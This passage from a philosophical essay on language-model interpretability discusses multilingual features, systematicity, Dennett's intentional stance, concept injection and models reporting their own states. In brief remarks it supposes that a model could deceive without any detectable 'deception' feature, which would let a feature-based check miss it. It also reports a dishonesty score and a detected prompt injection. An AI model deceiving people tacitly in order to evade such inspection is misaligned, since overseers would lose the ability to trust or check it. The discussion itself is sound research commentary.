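Of the 27 features in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues call multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to stay in all three graphs. The languages therefore share a good deal, though less than the simplified diagrams suggest. The features for "large" also push more directly towards English words, while answers in other languages depend more on the language-specific features.

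To see whether such sharing is common, the team compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They divided the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. Anthropic's announcement, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, says that Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The increase in overlap was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese. This is useful evidence because English and French share many spellings, and a feature could respond to those without responding to meaning. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a series of models trained on different mixtures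 of languages. Their representations were nearly identical across languages, and language-specific processing emerged in the later layers.

### Changing one part at a time

Lindsey and colleagues then edited Haiku itself, in three ways:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had found using an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
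- They replaced the features for size with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave an opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features that track the language with those for another language. The model gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

As with the bridge feature, the researchers chose the labels before they measured these effects, so the results could have contradicted them.

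The synonym features needed six times the strength they had on the prompt they came from, so the usual doubt about strong steering applies. But the answer changed at about four times their original strength in every language, which would be a coincidence if each language had its own mechanism. The edits show that the model can use features found in English when it processes French, but not how much it relies on them for an ordinary French prompt. The graphs suggest that it normally uses some of them.

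The synonym and antonym features also had surprisingly similar encoder directions, which determine what activates them. These directions all had positive inner products with each other, even though the features lead to opposite answers. Someone who compared only these directions might think the features meant much the same thing.

### What the tracing leaves out

The original method records where the attention layers move information but doesn't explain why they move it there. That explanation seems necessary for understanding the step from "small" to "large". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method and returned to the French prompt. They found that a limited set of attention heads (parts of an attention layer that each choose which tokens to take information from) carried out the step. When they turned down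 the "opposite" features that help direct these heads, the model stopped predicting "grand" and instead predicted "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible", so it still answered in French with a word for "small" but no longer gave the opposite.

A transcoder is also an imperfect copy of the model, so a graph is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original. Even then, some effects on other features follow automatically from how the team intervenes, so they regard changes in the model's answers as the best evidence. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because they published successes, the opposites case shows that a model can work this way but not how often models do.

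The parts could also belong to the transcoder rather than the model, but in at least one case the intermediate step doesn't depend on a dictionary that researchers trained. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated another case from the Haiku study, in which the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 instead of a learned dictionary. Small sets of neurons encoded steps such as the one from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer.

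### What a concept has to do

The shared features carry information that the model uses to reach its answer, but having a concept takes more than that. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute about what concepts are by asking what they do. Someone with the concept of a metro can tell, fairly reliably, that it applies to the systems in Munich and London. A child with the concept of addition can solve problems she has never seen. Other philosophers emphasize inference, as in conceptual role semantics, or the ability to combine concepts. Gareth Evans's *generality constraint* is a strong version of the requirement that concepts combine. If you can think that the box is small and that the soup is hot, you must also be able to think that the box is hot.

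The opposites experiment tests part of each requirement:

| Requirement | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Application to new instances | Whether the same features respond to "small" and its translations | Whether they respond correctly to things unlike those in the training text |
| Use in inference | Whether "opposite" and "small" together lead to "large" | Whether "small" leads to other conclusions, for example about what fits in a box |
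| Free recombination | Nine of twelve combinations of operation, operand and language | The other three, and cases where the arrangement of the parts matters |

The twelve combinations come from two operations (opposite and synonym), two operands ("small" and "hot") and three languages. The original prompts cover three combinations, and the first two edits cover three each. The remaining three, synonyms of "hot", would require changing the operation and the operand at once. If the parts are independent, making both edits together on the French prompt should produce a French synonym of "hot".

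The Dallas example is a better test of inference. When the researchers replaced Haiku's features for Texas with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", so the state is a step on the way to the answer. But they also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model combines something like an inference with something like a memorized association.

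This evidence doesn't settle what the "small" features denote, and similar evidence didn't settle it for the bridge feature either. The prompts ask about a word in quotation marks, so the features could denote small size or words that mean "small" in any language.

### Labels and parts

Lindsey and colleagues write that the model in a sense translates concepts into a "universal mental language". Fodor had argued for decades that people think in an inner language, but he meant one with a grammar as well as a vocabulary. In "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988), he and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks don't naturally provide the grammar.

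Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a small network with three nodes, labelled "A&B", "A" and "B". Activating the "A&B" node activates the other two, so the network seems to infer each half of a conjunction from the whole. But the labels don't affect how the network runs, and it would run the same way if we swapped or erased them. Although the label "A&B" contains the letter A, the A&B node doesn't contain the A node. A symbolic program can have one rule that takes any line with an "&" in it and writes down what comes before the "&", because the line really has those parts. The network needs another set of nodes and connections to make the same inference from "C&D".

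Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint is that the labels suggest a structure that the network lacks. This differs from the formality condition, under which the meanings of symbols do not affect how *any* computer runs. Feature labels could mislead in the same way. A model might have one feature for "opposite of small in French" and another for "opposite of small in Chinese", whose labels share most of their words even though the features share nothing. The edits to Haiku are evidence against this, because the researchers could change the operation, the operand or the language while keeping the other two.

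Fodor and Pylyshyn's second point is that thought needs parts that keep their identity in different combinations. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this *systematicity*, and explain it by saying that both thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) quotes their claim that nobody has "punctuate competence", the ability to have one such thought without the other. The parts also have to mean roughly the same thing in each combination, and it is less clear that features do. One of Haiku's Texas features responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with its role in the Dallas prompt. The same feature recurs, but different aspects of what it responds to matter in different prompts.

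The opposites experiment doesn't test arrangement. "Opposite" and "small" can combine in only one sensible way, so a plain list of the active features is enough to determine the answer. The example of John and the girl needs more than a list, because its features can combine in more than one sensible way.

### Two tests of the challenge

Woydt and colleagues think Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is still unanswered. They mainly criticize a 2023 study by Lake and Baroni, who trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. In each, the transformer saw examples of made-up words and the sequences of colours they stood for, then had to translate new phrases. Lake and Baroni reported that it generalized as systematically as people do.

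Woydt and colleagues compared the 200 test languages with the 100,000 used in training. In 179 of the 200, the rules for combining words had already occurred together in training, apart from which made-up word stood for which rule. The network could therefore have memorized these patterns and needed only to work out which word stood for which rule. When they ran it ten times on each test phrase, it was right only 41, 52 and 54 percent of the time on its three worst languages. In the worst, it confused the word for repeating something twice with the word for repeating it three times. These three results are weak evidence of its typical performance, since they are the worst of 200. But the examples of "three times" were clear, and a network with a general rule for "twice" should not have confused the two words so often.

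McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside networks instead. They start with the problem of arrangement. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding a list of numbers for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same total. One solution is a *tensor product representation*, which multiplies every number for a word by every number for its role in the sentence and arranges the results in a grid. Suppose that cats are (1, 0), dogs are (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Ignoring the verb, the grids for the two sentences are

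$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first column gives the subject and the second gives the object. The first grid therefore has cats as the subject and the second has dogs, although plain addition gives (1, 1) for both. In general, if **f**ᵢ stands for the *i*th word and **r**ᵢ for its role, the representation is

$$\mathbf{E} = W\Big(\sum_i \mathbf{f}_i \otimes \mathbf{r}_i\Big) + \mathbf{b}$$

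where *W* and **b** stretch, rotate and shift the result, and so can hide the structure from anyone who looks at the numbers.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's activations, replaced the activations with the formula's output, and ran the rest of the network. The network's behaviour changed little or not at all. They found such structure in seven language models, and studied one of them, GPT-OSS, on arithmetic, logic, code and language. They could also change the role of a single word. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

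The researchers choose which roles to try, but there are two reasons to doubt that they put the structure in themselves, as someone did with the recoded copying layer. First, they fit the formula to the network's states rather than its answers, and the formula is too simple to do much of the task itself. Second, when they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still worked on sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This would not happen if the network had an unrelated state for each pairing of a word with a role.

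Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept all of this. They had no objection in principle to a network that implements a symbolic system, but thought its details would then be irrelevant to psychology. The new results do weaken the claim that ordinary training doesn't produce such networks. Woydt and colleagues agree that a method that reliably produced them would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn, but deny that Lake and Baroni have one.

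### When a feature counts as a concept

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz propose a less demanding standard. They say that a model has *conceptual understanding* when it forms features that connect the different ways one thing or property can appear. One of their examples is a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to code that draws eyes. This is rather good evidence that the feature applies to varied instances. They add conditions much like Harding's tests of use and misrepresentation, and argue that features can meet both.

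In this account, links between features belong to a further level, *state-of-the-world understanding*, which builds on conceptual understanding. A model that connects Michael Jordan with basketball players has this kind of understanding. A feature can therefore resemble a concept even if no one has shown that it combines with other features. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, a feature that only responded to eyes would be just another labeled node.

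Freiesleben is more sceptical. In his view, part of a model represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if removing or changing it removes or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. He found little evidence that single units meet both conditions. In one image classifier, up to 37 units were associated with aeroplanes, and in a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8 percent on average. He challenges others to find individual units that respond to a human concept and whose removal destroys that concept's role.

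The "opposite" features in Haiku come close. They respond in several languages, and the model stops giving opposites when researchers turn the features down. But they do so as a group, and Kamath and colleagues report this for only one French sentence. Freiesleben's definition allows a part to be a combination of smaller ones, so a group could pass his test without resolving his doubts about single units. Passing would not by itself show that the model has a concept. Freiesleben compares such a part to the letter *m* in Newton's law of gravity, which represents mass, though nobody thinks the law has the concept of mass.

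*Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, September 2026) grants nearly everything that defenders of features want, including content, causal influence and real inference, but argues that a further question remains. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes, and give the same answers to every question about the map, including new ones. If both then received reports about which of the 15 possible connections exist in a new area, one might draw a new map while the other kept using the old one. No test on the old map could have shown which system would draw a new one.

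Similarly, Haiku might give the opposite of every adjective in every language without being able to work out an unfamiliar relation from examples. Wu concludes only that having a representation and being able to acquire one are different abilities that need different evidence, not that Haiku lacks the concept of an opposite. This distinction helps explain how the results of both tests of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge could be right. Lake and Baroni's network had to work out new rules from a few examples, while McCoy and colleagues mostly examined how networks represent structures they can already handle.

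Researchers still disagree about how reliably networks combine their parts. They could narrow this factual disagreement by fitting the tensor product formula to the network that confused "twice" with "three times". If its states differed for the two words even when it gave the wrong answer, the network would have the parts but use them badly. Otherwise, it would lack one of the parts. Freiesleben's factual disagreement with Beckmann and Queloz is smaller than it seems, because he doubts that single units represent concepts, while they discuss directions, which can spread across many neurons.

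Whether the eye feature is a concept depends mostly on how "concept" is defined. Two people could agree on everything that activates the feature and everything it affects, yet disagree because only one of them requires concepts to combine freely. The definition matters when somebody relies on a feature's label. A "deception" feature might respond to deception in every language but be equally active whether the user is deceiving the model or the model is deceiving the user. It would pass a test of application to new instances, but anyone who wanted to know who was deceiving whom would need further evidence.

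## A chess program, and a model that names its own states

Researchers who ask whether a feature is a concept usually start from one direction in a network and ask what it does, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the whole system. In a 1977 review of a book by Fodor, he recalled how the designer of a chess program had criticized a rival program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. This description was useful because it told opponents that they could expect to chase the program's queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many other things, but nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

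For example, suppose a program counts the squares its pieces can move to and picks the move that makes the total highest. After both players have advanced the king's pawn two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares from d1 but could reach 13 from h5. Moving a knight from g1 to f3 raises the knight's count only from 3 to 5, and leaves the queen only one square to move to. So the program brings out its queen. It will tend to do so in other openings too, although its one rule is the same for every piece and contains nothing about the opening.

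Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as an agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, a system has a belief if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in some detail. The strategy also has to tell us something we didn't already know. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is fails this requirement, because we already expected it to stay there. The belief about the queen belongs to the chess program as a whole, and no part has to represent it.

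### Content without a feature

If Dennett is right, a network can have content that no feature carries. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used this idea to argue against what he called the *strong feature hypothesis*, the hypothesis that everything a network computes with is a direction in its activations and that each direction has one meaning people can understand. If this were true, a big enough catalogue of features would describe the whole network, and people could check whether a model was safe by going through the catalogue. Smith thought there was good evidence that networks represent some things as directions, but little evidence that they represent everything this way.

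He relied on Dennett's distinction between explicit and *tacit* representation. A system represents a rule tacitly if it reliably behaves as the rule requires, though no part of it encodes the rule. Saying that a chess player finds legal moves by looking at a board in her head doesn't explain how she finds the legal moves on that board. Even if she also has a stored rule about how knights move, something has to apply it. Applying a rule can't always involve consulting another rule, so at some point the system has to do the right thing without looking anything up.

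Smith's other example was AlphaZero, a chess system that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It might choose one move over another because of a search 200 moves deep. Some state records which move it chose, but perhaps no state records why, because the reasons are spread over the whole search.

A model might similarly deceive people reliably without having a "deception" feature, so failing to find one would not show that the model was honest. A larger dictionary might have included features for the London boroughs where researchers found none, but it wouldn't help with tacit deception, because there would be no feature to find.

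Smith also pointed out that a direction can have a clear function without a meaning that anyone could guess from the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have one too. We would probably learn nothing about the counter by looking at the texts on which it was high.

His argument shows that some of what a system knows must be tacit, but not which parts. Perhaps only basic operations are tacit, and anything as complicated as a plan to deceive needs explicit states. The chess program is some evidence against this, since its preference for bringing its queen out early is fairly sophisticated, yet the program doesn't represent it. But a plan that has to adapt to what each listener knows is more complicated than a preference for one kind of move.

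### Whether anyone has to interpret

Dennett's view makes all content depend on an interpreter only in the sense that an interpreter *could* ascribe the content successfully, which doesn't require that an interpreter exists. Similarly, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. If two chess programs play each other overnight in an empty building, an observer taking the intentional stance would still have predicted when the queen came out.

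However, we have to decide how accurate the predictions must be and how much effort they must save compared with working through the code. Dennett accepted this, but argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that the patterns exist whether or not anyone needs them. Someone who could calculate every step of the program could predict its moves without attributing beliefs to it, but they would miss something if they didn't notice that a short description covers thousands of games.

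Dennett's view also allows ties between interpretations. The four-symbol program behaves as predicted whether we treat it as playing chess or as fighting a war, so neither interpretation is better. He expected ties to become rarer as a system gains more connections to its surroundings, because fewer interpretations will fit them all.

The philosopher Frances Egan gives the interpreter a larger role. She holds that a computational theory, such as a theory of vision, specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes. The claim that a visual mechanism represents *edges* is a *gloss* that theorists add to connect the mathematics with what they wanted to explain, such as how we see objects. If the same mechanism were connected to an ear, it would compute the same function, but the gloss about edges would be useless.

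On this view, the autoencoder's formula and the later layers' responses to the code-error feature belong to the theory, while "error in code" belongs to the gloss. Labels can still be better or worse. "Coffee", for example, was a misleading gloss on a feature that responded to coffins. But a gloss serves somebody's purposes. If nobody ever studied the network, it would compute the same functions, but on Egan's view there would be no gloss describing them as being about errors. So for labels like these, her view comes much closer than Dennett's to requiring an actual interpreter.

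In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers treats interpretation more as a method of discovery. He argues that finding active concepts isn't enough, because *kill* and *humans* could be part of either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and a model could represent either phrase as a goal or only as a supposition. He proposes *thought logging*, a running record of a system's judgments and goals. His sample log, also about chess, lists the goal of winning, a judgment with 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself.

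The project descends from *radical interpretation*, which Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed in the 1970s. Davidson asked how one could work out what a stranger believes and means from behaviour alone. Lewis asked how one could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Chalmers adds a computational version for AI systems, which starts from their weights, activations, inputs and history, and if necessary from facts about their surroundings. In each version the interpreter tries to find the answer but doesn't make it true, just as someone who solves an equation doesn't make its solution true.

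Sometimes there may be no definite answer. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". For models whose answers depend on the prompt, Chalmers suggests a category that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

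A log would also have to leave things out, because somebody who believes that it's raining arguably also believes endless other things that follow from it, such as that it's raining or Paris is in France. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgments, or only the most important attitudes. A log of active judgments would miss the chess program's view about its queen, which is only a tendency in how it chooses moves.

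### Why the predictions succeed

A realist about content can object that Dennett has the order of explanation backwards. If we keep predicting correctly that the program will bring its queen out, something must explain our success. The obvious explanation is that the program has inner states that cause the move, and the realist thinks an ascription of content is correct only if it describes such states.

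Ned Block made a well-known version of this objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation only because it had a stored reply to everything anyone might say in the time available. In principle, we could do the same with chess by listing the move the square-counting program would make in every possible position. A machine that looked up its moves in the list would bring out its queen just as early. We could predict its moves equally well from the intentional stance, but it seems odd to say that the machine thinks anything about queens.

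Dennett's defender could reply that we should also predict what the systems would do in unusual circumstances. If the rules changed so that the queen could move only one square at a time, a program with the explicit instruction "bring the queen out early" would still do so, while the square-counting program would mostly leave it at home. The lookup machine would output moves that were no longer legal. So the three systems deserve different interpretations after all. This is a good reply, but it makes the internal workings relevant to which interpretation is correct. Chalmers notes that approaches like Lewis's have gradually replaced purely behavioural ones.

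Realists don't need a separate state for every attitude, either. In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replied to Dennett that a system can follow a rule without representing it, but has to represent the things it applies the rule to. The chess program must have some record of where its queen is, or it couldn't count the queen's squares. In Othello-GPT, researchers found states for the discs, but the rule about trapping them may likewise exist only in how later neurons respond to those states.

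I think Fodor and Dennett can both be right about the queen. The example shows that we can truly ascribe a content to a system that has no separate vehicle for it, but the chess program still has vehicles for other contents.

### Asking the model

Perhaps a language model can replace the outside interpreter by reporting its own states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on several of Anthropic's models with a method he calls *concept injection*:

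1. Ask the model to talk about a word such as "bread", and record its activation just before it answers.
2. Subtract the average activation for 100 other words. The difference is the *concept vector* for "bread".
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, add the concept vector to its activations from just before this question onwards.

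A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise the report could have been based on the model's own repeated writing about bread. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never reported detecting a thought.

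A model with a false alarm rate of 3 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 trials without a false alarm. Even at that rate, it would make about 20 correct reports for every 3 false alarms, so 87 percent of its reports would be right. Denials are much less informative. If the model denied detecting anything in every unsuccessful injection trial, about 44 percent of its denials would come from trials with an injection.

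To check whether injection just makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model didn't say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it mention the injected concept. In this version, the model was to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18 percent of the injections.

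The reports depend a lot on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 injection trials suggested introspection. Training matters too, since models that had only learned to predict text detected injections no more often than they raised false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection without false alarms, and they attribute the ability largely to later training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained to report injections. It correctly named "volcano", a concept not injected during training.

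### Words that a model is ready to say

Injection adds something that wouldn't otherwise be in the model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, instead looks for states that a model can already report. Its method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Increasing the activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later in the text.

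To find these directions, the researchers measure how small changes in one layer affect the last:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here **h** is the activation either in layer ℓ at token *t* or in the final layer at the same or a later token *t′*. The average covers many such pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. The researchers multiply an activation by this matrix and then apply the model's final step, which turns activations into scores for tokens. This ranks the words that the activation disposes the model to output. They define an activation's *J-space* component as the part that a few of these directions can reproduce.

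When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" ranked high just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, it answered "Rugby". They then split concept vectors like Lindsey's into two parts. The J-space part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variance, yet swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers on 59 percent of trials. Swapping the rest at the same magnitude did so on 5 percent of trials.

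The model also uses these states when it isn't reporting anything. It answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but "6" when the researchers replaced its "spider" state with its "ant" state. They made similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and 70 percent of the swaps produced the answer that fitted the new step.

A report can also differ from what the rest of the model does. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the direction for the passage's language with that for another. For a Spanish passage, swapping Spanish with French had these effects:

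| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after a French sentence has been inserted | Yes | Yes |

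So the model must have other states that carry information about Spanish, and it uses them to write Spanish but not to name the language. Dennett's interpreter would have trouble saying which language the model thinks it is reading, because "French" predicts the first three answers and "Spanish" predicts the last two.

The labels in this study have an advantage over those for autoencoder features because they come from the model's effect on its own output, not from people's guesses based on examples. But the method only finds directions for single tokens. When the model recognized a prompt injection (an attempt to slip instructions into text that a model reads), "prompt" and "injection" appeared separately, and a reader had to put them together. A disposition to say "coffin" also doesn't guarantee that the model has a concept of coffins.

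### Whether the model interprets itself

A model that reports an injected thought interprets itself in the thin sense in which a lock reads a key, because its later layers respond to the activation and produce a suitable word. Interpreting itself in a fuller sense would require another state that is about that activation. Lindsey lists this among his criteria for introspection, but says he hasn't demonstrated it directly. To report detecting a thought, the model must somehow register that something is unusual. A mechanism for detecting activations that don't fit their context might be enough for this, just as a smoke alarm can detect smoke without having any state that is about the alarm itself.

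A model may also detect a thought without identifying what it is about. Lindsey injected random directions at a much higher strength, and the model still detected 9 out of 100. The words it gave for them had no discernible pattern. He suspects that it made up the words, even if it had detected something.

Even if a model has a further state about its "bread" state, that further state can't be what ultimately gives the "bread" state its meaning, or the regress of interpreters would start again. *Training Introspective Behavior* suggests another reason to doubt that content depends on being reported. If content did depend on reports, training a model to report its states could give content to many of them at once, including those for volcanoes, even though the training wasn't about any of them in particular.

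The model's report also doesn't show which of several possible contents a state has. If the model says "bread", the state could be about bread or about the word "bread", since either would produce the same answer. Lindsey counts the answer as correct because it matches the word he used to make the vector, but he acknowledges that the vector may have other meanings for the model. The "coff" feature would be a good test. If a model with that feature injected said it detected a thought about coffee, this might only be because "coff" is often the start of "coffee".

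The report does give the state a wider role. In another experiment, Lindsey asked the model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but forced its answer to be "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model said it was an accident. But when he injected the "bread" vector into its activations on the earlier sentence, the model accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. It apparently compared the word with its earlier activations, much as the cloakroom attendant used her book to notice that she had handed over the wrong coat.

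States that a model can report can also influence its behavior when nobody asks about them. The July 2026 researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its dishonesty score on one set of tasks then fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, even without an interruption. When the researchers removed the directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22.

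### Words without intentions

Some people would say that the model's reports mean nothing because the model doesn't intend anything by them. The philosopher Paul Grice explained meaning something by an utterance as intending to affect an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender and three colleagues wrote that a language model's text is produced without communicative intent. If meaning requires that intent and models lack it, then "I detect a thought about bread" is no more a statement than a pattern in the sand that happens to look like writing.

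One reply is that words have meanings in a language, whatever the speaker intends. A railway station's software might announce that the 9:14 to Leeds is cancelled. Nobody intended that sentence, but passengers understand it, and it is false if the train is running. Chalmers similarly says that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the natural languages they use. He cites the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen, who asked in 2023 whether language models refer.

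A sceptic can't distinguish the two cases by saying that people intended the software to announce trains, because developers also intend chatbots to answer questions. New names are a harder problem for the reply. If a model makes up a name for a theorem it has just stated, it can't inherit the name's meaning from anyone. Perhaps the name gets its meaning when people start to use it. Or perhaps the model intends to name the theorem, in the sense that treating it as having this intention predicts how it will go on using the name. The chess program thinks it should get its queen out early in the same sense. Grice's followers might reasonably find that sense of "intend" too weak.

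Inheritance also explains less about the content of features than about the meaning of words. "Bread" means bread because generations of English speakers have used it that way, but nobody has used a direction in a model's activations as a word. Suppose we swapped "Spanish" and "French" in the table that turns the model's output numbers into text. When the model read a Spanish passage, its activations would be the same as before, but it would print "French". That answer would be wrong because of what "French" means in English. Whether the state itself was about Spanish would depend on its causes, its use in the network or its history, as it did before anyone asked the model to report it.
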